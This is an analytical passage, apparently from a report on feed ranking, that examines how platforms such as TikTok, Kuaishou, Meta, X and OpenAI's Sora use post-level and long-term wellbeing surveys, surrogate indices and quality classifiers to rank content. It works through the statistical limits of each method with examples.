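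A model can also predict answers well but be of little use for ranking. Suppose Ana gives nearly everything five stars and Ben gives nearly everything three. A model that can tell Ana from Ben will predict their answers quite accurately, but ranking Ben's feed requires predicting which of two videos he would rate higher. The three most important inputs to TikTok's model were language, region and device, which describe the viewer more than the video (though they may also help to match the two). Hardly anyone answers surveys about several videos, so Yu and colleagues could not use the surveys to check whether the model put one person's videos in the right order. They used likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead.

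Finally, the platform adds the prediction to the value model, with a weight of its own:

new score(v, p) = old score(v, p) + wₛ·Pₛ(v, p)

Pₛ is the predicted probability that viewer v would answer favourably about post p. In the invented example from the first chapter, the dog clip scored 0.48 and the appeal for blood donors 0.40. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the woman would call the clip worth her time and a 65 per cent chance that she would say so about the appeal. If Pₛ has a weight of 1, the appeal ranks first, by 1.05 to 0.98. If the weight is 0.2, the clip ranks first, by 0.58 to 0.53. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it, even if it gives their answers too little weight to change much.

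Meta says a high predicted interest match gives a video a "modest boost". Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions used to rank these videos. They include how long someone will watch, whether they will like the video and whether they will hide it, but not how they would answer a survey. The list is incomplete, so the omission doesn't contradict Meta's engineers, but it suggests the survey has a minor role.

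### Do people give better answers afterwards?

Platforms that rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer survey questions report getting better answers. Kuaishou tested its system for a week in two parts of its service, and Meta's test covered more than 10 million users. TikTok mainly asked users about complaints, such as whether a video was inappropriate for the platform.

| System | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
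|---|---|---|
| Facebook short videos | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, first setting | Satisfied +0.93%, dissatisfied −0.65% | Viewing time +0.56% |
| Kuaishou, second setting | Satisfied +0.53%, dissatisfied −1.13% | Viewing time +0.46% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because each company used the same kind of question to train the ranking and to judge it. If the question doesn't cover something important, the test won't measure it either. The people answering may also have changed. Li and colleagues report that the rate of positive and negative answers rose by about 1.6 per cent in both settings, more than satisfaction did.

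A Facebook test from 2020 used a more independent measure, views of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues report that these views fell by 12 per cent over 15 days when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts. Facebook had not asked respondents about accuracy, so their answers must have carried some information about quality that the existing ranking lacked or underweighted.

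Surveys seem to add most when different kinds of behaviour conflict. A viewer might watch one video to the end without reacting, and like another after a few seconds. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou trained a model to estimate its uncertainty about each video, based largely on such conflicts. They then compared how behaviour and questionnaire answers ranked pairs of videos. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the two rankings. A platform that can ask only a few questions might do well to ask more of them about videos with high uncertainty, as long as it records each video's chance of being chosen so that it can correct for the uneven sampling later.

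### What the answers leave out

The wording matters a great deal. Participants at the workshop had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Similarly, the woman with the blood appeal would clearly choose the dog if the app asked what she enjoyed, but she may well choose the appeal if it asked what was worth her time. Neither question is neutral, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could search for an innocuous question whose answers happen to justify a controversial demotion.

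On five-point scales, most answers are a 4 or a 5. A twenty-second video can easily be "worth your time", so the question separates bad videos from acceptable ones but hardly separates acceptable from excellent. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Reducing the answers to yes or no, as Meta does, makes training easier but discards any difference respondents expressed between a 4 and a 5.

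The timing of a survey can exclude the worst experiences. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched a video for at least seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge. But someone who is horrified by the first two seconds and swipes away will never be asked. Some people who are asked will tap an answer at random to dismiss the question, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Weighting increases the effect of these careless answers when they come from people who seldom respond, since each answer may count as a hundred.

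Better survey design could reduce all of these problems, but it can't do much about benefits and harms that the viewer doesn't know about yet. Li and colleagues deliberately measure the immediate experience of watching, on the theory that asking people directly is a good way to learn how an experience felt. But someone who has just watched a video about treating back pain can say whether it was clear and encouraging, but not whether the exercises work. A false video may even get better ratings than a true one, since its maker can promise more.

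YouTube acknowledges that some people report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It does not want to recommend those videos however high their ratings, so it lets other judgements overrule the survey. Asking viewers again a month later would help in some cases. Someone who watched a video about back pain, for example, may know by then whether their back is better or worse. But most people will not remember a particular video after a month, and believers in a flat Earth will probably be as satisfied as before.

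Surveys of viewers also leave out people who don't watch. Stanford researcher Becca Lewis told Fortune, in an interview about YouTube's plans, that a channel's loyal viewers typically rate it highly. One of Lewis's examples was a political channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. The people it might harm are unlikely to watch it, and so unlikely to be surveyed. Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit similarly found that a feed built from users' stated preferences removed insults to their own side but not insults to the other.

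### How much is a weak prediction worth?

One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. Even predictions this weak can be of some use because a feed is very selective. X, for instance, chooses 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, or roughly the top 1 per cent.

Suppose predictions, answers and benefits all follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, across the posts that one viewer might see. The top 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected answer for the posts with the highest predictions is

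0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 SD

above average. How much good this does depends on how closely the answers follow real benefit to the viewer. No platform has published that correlation, so 0.3 is only an assumption here. If the prediction has no connection with benefit except through the answer, the expected gain in benefit is

0.2 × 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.16 SD

This figure is measured in units of the spread of benefit across posts, so it can't be compared with the effects on people's wellbeing in earlier chapters. Even a post in the top 1 per cent might do very little for anyone. The table compares this result with some alternatives under the same assumptions.

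| How the platform picks the top 1% | Average answer (SD) | Average benefit (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer, correlation 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Predicted answer, correlation 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| Actual answers, if everyone gave one | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| Actual benefit, if anyone could see it | 0.80 | 2.67 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the platform achieves 6 per cent of the gain it could achieve by observing benefit directly. Doubling the accuracy of the prediction would double this gain, and so would asking a question whose answers followed benefit twice as closely. Engineers have mostly worked on the prediction, which they can check against held-back answers, but it is hard to check how closely the answers follow benefit.

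The assumption that answers are normally distributed is certainly wrong for a question that mostly gets 4s and 5s. If the average answer is 4.3 and the SD is 0.9, a 5 is less than 0.8 SD above average, so the 2.67 SD in the third row is impossible. The 0.53 SD in the first row would raise the average to about 4.8, which is possible but close to the maximum of 5.

The other assumption, that prediction and benefit are connected only through the answer, matters more. If it is wrong, the gain could be larger or smaller. Suppose half of the variation in answers is noise from careless taps and passing moods, and this noise is unrelated to both prediction and benefit. Prediction and benefit would then each correlate more strongly with people's real opinions than with their answers, and the gain would double to 0.32 SD.

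But the prediction could also favour posts that do people less good than their ratings suggest. For instance, a model that relies on viewing time may rank videos that keep people up late above others, and people may rate those videos no lower than the rest. Among posts with the same answer, a correlation of only −0.064 between prediction and benefit would cancel the gain of 0.16 SD. At −0.1, the chosen posts would be 0.09 SD worse than average. Such a small correlation would be very hard to detect, even if benefit were observable.

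Surveys may still help. A gain of 0.16 SD with almost no downside would be well worth having, and predicted engagement has the same weakness and doesn't involve asking viewers anything. But better survey answers are not enough to show that a feed is doing people more good.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta used return visits as a benchmark for comparing survey questions. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a new question on a large social media platform's video feed, asking viewers how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The researchers compared it with two established questions, which asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time and how far it matched the viewer's interests. All three questions had five possible answers.

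The researchers first interviewed eight people to check that the new question made sense. They then collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, using a separate survey for each question. The surveys appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for who responded.

For each question, they then trained a model to predict whether the person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, their reactions to the video, its topic, and details such as their age group. The researchers measured how much adding the survey answer improved the predictions.

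| Survey answer added to the model | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance that they would return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

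Five percentage points is a lot to learn from one tap about one video, on top of a month of records. The answer probably depends partly on the person's plans and habits rather than on the video. Someone who plans to delete the app that evening will answer "unlikely" whatever the video, and someone who opens it every morning on the train will answer "likely". Those answers predict the next day's visits very well, but they don't help decide which video to show either person. The other two questions ask only about the video, so their answers are less likely to reflect such plans.

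Only an experiment with the ranking itself could show whether the new question improves it. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely", leaving out the neutral answers. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 lost points, with larger losses for lower probabilities, and those in between kept their scores. The researchers aimed for 80 per cent of the boosts and 60 per cent of the demotions to match what viewers would have said.

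In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.056. Likes rose by 0.169 per cent and skips fell by 0.188 per cent. Complaints changed more, with reported content down 1.36 per cent, negative feedback down 1.53 per cent and "not interested" responses down 2.6 per cent. The published table gives all of these as percentage changes, but its caption and the text call them percentage points. They must be relative changes, because a count such as sessions per user can't be measured in percentage points. A fall of 1.36 per cent means that 1,000 reports became about 986. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, the rise in sessions amounts to about one extra visit a year.

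The test compared the new ranking only with the old one, not with one using "worth your time", so it does not show that the new question is the best one to rank by. Meta's other project is a reason to doubt that it is. Answers about interests did not significantly improve predictions of next-day visits, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest match improved retention on Facebook. These results can both be true, because predicting which people will come back is different from measuring how a change in the videos affects everyone's visits. But if they are, how well a question predicts who returns the next day is a poor basis for choosing which question to rank by.

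Bakhshi and colleagues have a reasonable case for their approach. Without an outside check, a company picks whichever question its designers like and cannot tell whether people mean what they say. A return visit takes more effort than a tap, so it is some evidence that the stated intention was real. The new question also gives users with little history a way to influence their feeds. And since visits rose and complaints fell, the company had no commercial reason to abandon the change, which is not true of most proposals to improve feeds.

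The objection is that this test favours survey answers that agree with retention, when the main reason to run a survey is to find out where retention is misleading. In the two-selves model, the woman whose feed became harder to stop watching kept coming back after her benefit had halved. She could honestly say she was "very likely" to return for more videos like these, yet might say they were "barely" worth her time. The second answer would not help predict whether she visits tomorrow, but it would be more useful to a platform that wanted to know how she was doing. The reader who needed the mole instructions only once may think that post completely worth the time and have no wish to see another.

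"Worth your time" may have added nothing because the question is too easy to satisfy, so the answers contain little information. Or the answers may measure a kind of value that doesn't affect visits. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no measure of benefit apart from retention.

Li and colleagues make a similar choice when they check Kuaishou's questionnaire. They find that satisfied viewers also watch and react more than usual, and take this as support for relying on the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues instead see it as a strength of their question that the answers overlap very little with likes, comments and viewing time. Some agreement with behaviour is reassuring, but a survey that agreed with it completely would add nothing to the behavioural data.

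The published version of *Retentive Relevance* is more careful than the 2025 preprint. It says that such feedback helps align systems with users' "stated interests and values", where the preprint said "long-term interests and values". It adds that a next-day prediction and a two-week test do not establish any longer-term value to users.

A platform could learn more by asking the same people both questions about the same video. People's average answers to the two questions, within a type of content, had a correlation of 0.63, so about 60 per cent of the variation in one is not explained by the other. Some of that variation is noise, and the rest would include videos that people expect to come back for but do not think are worth their time. Separate surveys cannot show how many such videos there are.

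## Could long-term wellbeing surveys steer a feed?

Six months after watching a video about back pain, a man knows whether the exercises worked, but he has probably forgotten the video, so the platform can only ask how he is doing. User-level surveys cover a person's overall experience, attitudes or life rather than a single post. The answers can reflect benefits and harms that took months to appear, but the platform can't tell from them which of the thousands of posts the person saw in that time contributed.

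### What a platform can ask

User-level questions range from a person's whole life to one unpleasant incident. The examples below are typical wordings.

| Subject | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with your life these days?" | Effects of every kind, including ones nobody thought to ask about | Most effects of a feed, which are tiny beside those of health, money and family |
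| Recent mood | "In the past two weeks, how often have you felt calm?" | Changes within weeks, even if the person doesn't connect them with the app | Knowledge, skills and friendships that pay off later |
| Regret | "How much of your time here yesterday do you wish you had spent on something else?" | A gap between what people did and what they endorse | Harms they haven't noticed, and harms to others |
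| Specific experiences | "In the past seven days, has anyone harassed you on this app?" | A problem that the platform can act on | Anything not on the list, and often how much it mattered |

The questions about life and mood don't mention the app. This is an advantage in an experiment because respondents only have to report how they are, and researchers can measure the ranking's effect by comparing the groups.

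Questions about regret ask respondents to judge the app themselves. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats regret or a loss of self-control among "meaningful numbers" of users as a sign that a platform is failing them, and suggests outside surveys of regret as a check on platforms. But high regret is better evidence of harm than low regret is of benefit, because someone who believes in a quack cure for back pain may not regret the time they spent on the app.

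Some surveys cover a single session. In 2023 YouTube asked people what had been wrong with their homepage that day, offering answers such as too many "clickbait" videos, too many celebrities and too few new topics. Such answers depend more directly on the ranking than life satisfaction does, and they can reveal problems with the mix of videos that ratings of single videos would miss.

### Why narrow questions move and broad ones don't

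Meta has run a large survey, called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), about users' specific experiences. It measured the share of Facebook and Instagram users who reported encountering problems in the previous seven days, including bullying and harassment, nudity, misinformation, impersonation, and links to pages with too many advertisements.

Meta also has software to detect harassment, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that such software misses much of what makes an experience harassment, such as the relationship between the two people. "See you outside school" is friendly from a classmate but frightening from a man who has been following the recipient for weeks. Survey wording matters for similar reasons. In 2020 Instagram compared users who had its recent product changes with a holdout group and found that the changes had reduced how severe people said the bullying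 was but not how many people reported it, so a yes-or-no question would have shown no improvement.

The Neely Social Media Index, which the University of Southern California's Neely Center started in 2023, is an outside counterpart to Meta's surveys. It repeatedly surveys a panel of American adults about the platforms they have used in the past 28 days. Its questions about good and bad experiences are much the same as the four in the trial of five rankings. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Neely Center has replicated many results from platforms' internal comparisons with competitors, for instance on bad experiences with political content.

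The index covers several platforms and none of them runs it, so a company can't choose questions that make it look good. But its comparisons don't isolate the effect of a feed. If more people report upsetting posts on X than on Pinterest, the cause may be X's ranking, or it may be that people go to X for war news and to Pinterest for decorating ideas.

Participants at the industry workshop had found specific experiences easier to change than broad measures, sometimes because a platform can affect those experiences almost directly. For example, if it gives more weight to its nudity detector, fewer people will report having seen nudity.

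Broad outcomes such as life satisfaction are several steps further from a ranking change than narrow ones such as harassment, and the effect can shrink at each step. Suppose a new ranking reduces harassment by 0.1 SD, 1 SD less harassment improves mood by 0.2 SD, and a 1 SD improvement in mood raises life satisfaction by 0.5 SD. The ranking then improves mood by 0.02 SD and life satisfaction by 0.01 SD. Detecting the change in harassment takes about 1,600 people per group, while detecting the change in life satisfaction takes about 157,000.

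Even satisfaction with the platform itself is hard to move. When Facebook switched to favouring "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Later large-sample tests of the same switch found effects on satisfaction with the feed that were barely significant or not significant. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

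Platforms therefore have a practical reason to prefer narrow questions, but a good result on one is weaker evidence that people's lives improved. A team could cut reports of nudity every quarter without making anyone happier. Harassment is a better target because there is little doubt that it hurts people. A long list of narrow questions would cover more of what matters, but someone would still have to decide what to include and how much each item counts.

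### X's "unregretted user-seconds"

In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that the platform's goal was "to maximize unregretted user-seconds". He complained that negative posts were increasing the total time people spent on X but not the time they didn't regret spending. Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app* quotes the post.

This is better than maximising time, but it has a flaw even if X could measure regret perfectly. If people spend T minutes on the app and regret a share r of them, their unregretted time is

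U = T × (1 − r)

Suppose an average user spends 60 minutes a day on X and regrets 24 of them, leaving 36 unregretted minutes. A new ranking raises the total to 80 minutes, of which the user regrets 40. The change counts as a success because the formula counts only unregretted minutes, which rise from 36 to 40, even though regretted minutes rise from 24 to 40. If the platform subtracted regretted minutes from unregretted ones, the score would fall from 12 to 0.

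X appears never to have published a measurement of regret, or a definition precise enough for others to measure it. *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Musk posted a graph of X's growth, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user-seconds. That figure was total time, whether or not people regretted it.

The closest thing to a survey was an open poll in which Musk asked how the feed compared with six months earlier and described the aim as maximising "unregretted user minutes". Gizmodo Australia reports that 49.5 per cent answered better, 15.9 per cent the same and 38.2 per cent worse. These total 103.6 per cent, so at least one figure must be wrong. Even with correct figures, the poll would cover only people who were still on the platform, saw Musk's post and chose to vote.

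X combines predicted engagements into a post's score, but regret is not among them. The closest is a prediction that someone will tap "not interested", which measures their reaction to one post rather than how they feel about an evening spent on the platform.

In June 2026, Musk said X's algorithm needed "a complete overhaul", and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the feed should show posts that preserve long-term relationships between users instead of optimising only for consumption (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026). By October, X was developing models to better predict how long people would look at a post and whether they would finish reading it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Such models would improve X's estimates of user-seconds, but people also finish reading things they regret. In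 December, Spider's Web described users as more and more engaged, but doubted that this meant they were satisfied (*Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej*, 2026).

### Sora's six-month test

OpenAI set a more precise goal for Sora, its app for making and watching short AI-generated videos, which launched on 30 September 2025. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. He said OpenAI would make significant changes if they didn't, and would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

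Few companies have set a goal as close to social impact for the viewer as the one for Sora. It compares life with the app to life without it, and includes a deadline and what should happen if the app fails. But the test counts only how many users are better off, not how much their lives change, so Sora would pass if it slightly improved life for 55 per cent of users and badly damaged it for the other 45 per cent.

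It is also hard to reconcile with another of Altman's principles, that of helping users get what they truly wanted, even if that was to "doom scroll and be angry". A user could ask for an angry feed in October, get it, and report in April that it had made their life worse. Altman did not explain which principle would then take priority.

OpenAI promised in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) to poll users on their wellbeing and offer them the option to adjust their feeds, and denied that it was optimising for time spent in the feed. Altman also mentioned "periodic checks" on users' mood and wellbeing. Polls used this way prompt individual users to adjust their own feeds, which is easier than ranking videos by wellbeing. If someone reports feeling low and chooses calmer videos, nobody has to work out which videos caused the low mood.

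The ranking seems to have relied on more familiar data. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists possible inputs including likes, comments, views, remixes, followed accounts, requests to see less of something, and the user's ChatGPT history. The list doesn't include answers about wellbeing, though OpenAI presented these inputs as examples. The document states that the feed's aim was to inspire people to create, and does not mention the six-month goal.

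On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, six days before the app's first public users could have looked back on six months of use. The app stopped working on 26 April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the company wanted to simplify its product range. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and Altman gave a similar explanation in an interview that Business Today (2026) quotes.

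*Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) gives another account of the same interview, in which Altman said that closing Sora avoided building the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. The two explanations are compatible, since an app that uses a lot of computing power is harder to justify if it can't hold people's attention. If Altman meant this, concern for users played some part in the decision, but only concern about a future version of Sora. OpenAI appears not to have published any results from its wellbeing polls, so the closure is not evidence that Sora made its users' lives worse or that the goal was unworkable.

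### People who have left don't answer

Altman's experience with TikTok illustrates a problem that the six-month test would have faced. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that Altman deliberately got "addicted" to the app to learn about it for Sora, spent three hours on it one Saturday and then deleted it. Judged by engagement, that Saturday would look like a great success for TikTok, but a survey of its active users a month later would have missed Altman because he had already quit.

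Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, worked out how much this can distort a survey. They studied a voice assistant, but the arithmetic applies to any product that people can stop using. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied and 400 are not. The next month, 90 per cent of the satisfied users come back (540 people), but only 60 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do (240). Another 100 people return after a break, and 60 of them are satisfied. The app now has 880 active users, 600 of them satisfied, so a survey that every active user answered would report 68 per cent satisfaction instead of 60.

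If s is the true share of satisfied users and g is the gap between the two groups' chances of returning, the general formula under Xiu and colleagues' simplifying assumptions is

error = s(1 − s)g / (1 − (1 − s)g)

With s = 0.6 and g = 0.3, the error is 0.072 / 0.88, or about 8 percentage points.

The gap of 0.3 is assumed, and is much larger than the effect they measured for a single bad experience. They sampled one request from each of about 14,000 users in August 2021, and human reviewers judged whether the assistant's reply was helpful. After adjusting for device, type of request and earlier activity, they found that an unhelpful reply lowered the user's chance of returning by at most 3.2 percentage points. The effect peaked after about a day and was no longer significant after a week. With a gap of 0.032, a true 60 per cent would be measured as 60.8. But the gap for feeds could be much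 larger, because someone who is dissatisfied with an app has usually had many bad experiences. Nobody seems to have published a figure for it.

Small differences in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave also add up if the people who leave never return. Suppose an app loses 2 per cent of its satisfied users and 10 per cent of its dissatisfied ones every month, and nobody new joins. The share of remaining users who are satisfied rises from 60 to 81 per cent in a year, which an executive could easily mistake for progress even though no individual has become more satisfied.

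Researchers can avoid missing people who quit the app by drawing the sample from everyone who was using it when the study began and contacting them elsewhere, for example by email. Xiu and colleagues similarly recommend sampling from a comprehensive list of users. A few platforms make the problem worse by asking about the last session at the start of the next one, which excludes anyone whose last session was so bad that they didn't come back.

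### Standards, causes and everything else

People who stay may also come to expect less. In a second study, Xiu and colleagues followed new users of the voice assistant for six months and measured how unusual their requests were. "What is the weather" scored low, and a question about barometric pressure scored high. In the first month, new users' requests scored 30 per cent higher than those of existing users, but the gap gradually closed. This was partly because people with unusual requests left, and apparently also because others learned to ask only what the assistant could handle. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests, so its success rate would have improved as they became rarer, even with no change to the software.

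Something similar could happen with a feed. A man who once hoped to find local news in it may settle for celebrity gossip. A year later, he may rate the feed as highly as before because he now judges it by a lower standard, even though an outside observer would call it worse.

It isn't always clear whether a change in standards makes a survey answer wrong. Suppose a feed full of other people's kitchens leads a woman to rate her unchanged life 6 instead of 7. The lower score reflects a real loss if she is now dissatisfied with a kitchen she used to like, but not if she feels the same as before and now reserves 7 for people with better kitchens. Her answer is 6 in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. Changing standards affect questions about mood less, and questions about concrete events such as bullying less still, although people's ideas of what counts as bullying can change too.

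Sora's six-month question was also hard to answer because it asked users to compare their lives with what they would have been like without the app. Someone who started using the app in the same month as a new medication may credit either for feeling better. The large deactivation trials needed thousands of participants to detect the effect of leaving a platform, so individuals are unlikely to detect it in themselves. Their answers may mostly reflect whether they like the app or think such apps are bad for people.

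If the average answers of two equally sized groups differ by 0.05 standard deviations because of their feeds, the feed accounts for about 0.06 per cent of the variation in answers. The rest comes from things like divorces, promotions, back pain and careless answers. A large randomised experiment can still detect the difference, but one person's answer is nearly useless for scoring the posts that person saw. A model trained to find posts that precede high life satisfaction would mostly pick out the posts that contented people like to look at.

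### Predicting a six-month result after two weeks

A platform may want to steer by users' wellbeing six months from now, but its engineers decide whether to launch changes after a week or two. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for this kind of problem, using the example of job training, where the effect on earnings may take a decade to measure.

The method has two steps. Write Y for wellbeing after six months and S for a set of measures available after two weeks, such as answers about recent experiences. The platform first takes a group of people for whom it has both and learns the average later wellbeing that goes with each set of early answers:

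h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

This predicted value is the surrogate index. The platform then runs a two-week experiment on a new ranking, calculates the index for every participant and compares the averages:

estimated long-term effect = average h(S) under the new ranking − average h(S) under the old ranking

In a hypothetical example, a platform asks users whether they learned something useful and whether something upset them. Six months later, it measures the same users' wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100. It then tests a new ranking for two weeks.

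| Answers after two weeks | Wellbeing six months later, from earlier data | Share of users, old ranking | Share of users, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something, not upset | 70 | 30% | 36% |
| Learned something, upset | 64 | 20% | 18% |
| Learned nothing, not upset | 66 | 30% | 30% |
| Learned nothing, upset | 60 | 20% | 16% |
| Average index | | 65.60 | 66.12 |

The predicted gain in wellbeing is 0.52 points, of which 0.36 come from upsetting fewer people and 0.16 from teaching more people something. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is 0.026 standard deviations, which is in the usual range for a change to a feed.

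The platform gets this estimate about five and a half months early and with far fewer participants. Detecting a difference of 0.52 points in wellbeing itself would take about 23,000 people per group. Detecting it in the index takes a little over 700, if there is enough earlier data to estimate h accurately. The index varies much less than wellbeing because it leaves out everything the two answers can't predict, such as a divorce the following month. But it also leaves out any effect of the ranking that doesn't show up in those answers.

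For this reason the method depends on three assumptions:

- The platform assigns people to the new and old rankings at random.
- Among people with the same early answers, those on the new ranking do no better or worse later than those on the old one. Statisticians call this surrogacy.
- The relationship between early answers and later wellbeing is the same in the earlier data as in the new experiment.

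A platform can guarantee only the first.

Surrogacy fails if the ranking affects wellbeing in a way the early measures miss. Suppose the new ranking is so interesting that people go to bed later, and six months of poor sleep lower their wellbeing by 1.5 points. They still learn more and get upset less, so the index shows a gain of 0.52 points. The true effect is a loss of 0.98 points (0.52 − 1.5). The platform would launch a harmful change, and a larger experiment would only make it more confident. The platform could add late-night use to the early measures, but only if somebody suspected sleep was the problem.

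The assumption can also fail even when no route is missing. People having a hard year may be both more easily upset by posts and less happy six months later. If this explains half of the six-point gap between upset and other users in the table, sparing someone an upsetting post gains three points, not six. The true benefit of the new ranking is then 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 points, so the index overstates it by about 50%.

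The third assumption is doubtful whenever a ranking changes the kind of content people are describing when they give an answer. In the earlier data, "I learned something useful" might mostly refer to recipes and repairs. If the new ranking favours confident health tips, more people will give the same answer, but some of the tips will be false and the later benefit will be smaller.

In the method's published successes, researchers predicted a long-term outcome from earlier readings of the same outcome. This is easier than predicting later wellbeing from answers about upsetting posts. Athey and colleagues studied a job training programme in California, using employment records from the first year and a half to estimate its effect on average employment over nine years. Their standard errors were 35 per cent smaller than those from the full nine-year records. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index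 as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed about 95 per cent of the time with those based on the outcome at 63 days.

A platform could include mood after two weeks among its early measures, so that predicting long-term wellbeing from them takes less extrapolation. Mood would reflect some of the effect of lost sleep, for instance. But it is a broad measure that barely changes in a typical test, so including it would also add noise.

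### From the index to the ranking formula

The surrogate index gives one number per person, but ranking a feed requires a score for each post. The platform can connect the two through experiments. It could add a prediction to the value model, such as whether the viewer will learn something from a post, and give it a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 for different groups of users. After two weeks, it would keep the weight that produced the highest average index. The six-month survey would then influence the ranking without anyone estimating how much a single post adds to a person's life.

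A platform's ranking system has hundreds of weights, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even for retention, companies can test only a small part of the possible combinations. Faster experiments would let them test more, but repeatedly selecting the weights that score best on the index also favours any that raise it without raising wellbeing.

Learning the index from past experiments would be safer than learning it from differences between people. The platform would look at which early effects of a ranking change predicted later effects on wellbeing. Since it assigned the rankings at random, people having a hard year would be spread evenly across the groups. But past changes hardly affected wellbeing, so most of the later effects in the data would be noise.

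One platform at the workshop suggested testing large ranking changes, with session-level surveys as an intermediate measure. This approach would suit long-term wellbeing surveys well. A platform could randomly assign users to a few very different feeds, survey them after two weeks, and survey everyone again after six months, including those who had left. In 2022, Stray and colleagues listed optimising for long-term outcomes as an open problem in the field, and no platform appears to have published a study of this kind with wellbeing as the outcome.

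## Can a classifier or language model judge whether a post does good?

A survey asking viewers how a post affected them would miss the patient who receives the woman's blood, but anyone who reads the appeal can see that it might save someone. A platform could therefore score posts by having people or software judge their likely effects on everyone.

A classifier or language model usually gives each post a single quality score, which the platform uses for every viewer. But a post's social impact depends on who sees it and what they would have seen instead, so a single score can only approximate it. A video on how to restart someone's heart does little good for a paramedic or for someone who has already watched ten like it.

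### How platforms make quality scores

According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms get quality scores from paid raters, fixed rules, or classifiers, which are models that learn to sort posts into categories from examples that people have labelled. Google pays raters to assess search results against written guidelines. Facebook's "click gap" rule is based on how much organic traffic a website gets. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

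Stray and colleagues (2021) describe how a platform typically builds a classifier, such as one for clickbait. Designers notice that misleading videos draw people in briefly, so they write a definition of clickbait. Workers label examples, and a model learns from the labels. The platform can then lower the ranking of posts the model flags, or favour launching product changes that make such posts rarer.

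This works for clickbait partly because few people defend it. Truth is harder to judge, since checking a video of a riot may mean finding a witness. Platforms often score something easier to assess, such as the website a story comes from. Facebook had secret "news ecosystem quality" scores that rated publishers on their journalism. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook gave these scores more weight a few days after the 2020 presidential election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. This made CNN and NPR more visible and the partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but executives said the change had always been temporary. The change was also crude, because a publisher's high score raised its mistaken stories along with its accurate ones.

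### Good or bad for the world

Facebook also asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Unlike "Was this worth your time?", this question is about a post's effects on everybody. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. They called its output P(Bad for the World), meaning the probability that a user would give a post that rating, according to The Information.

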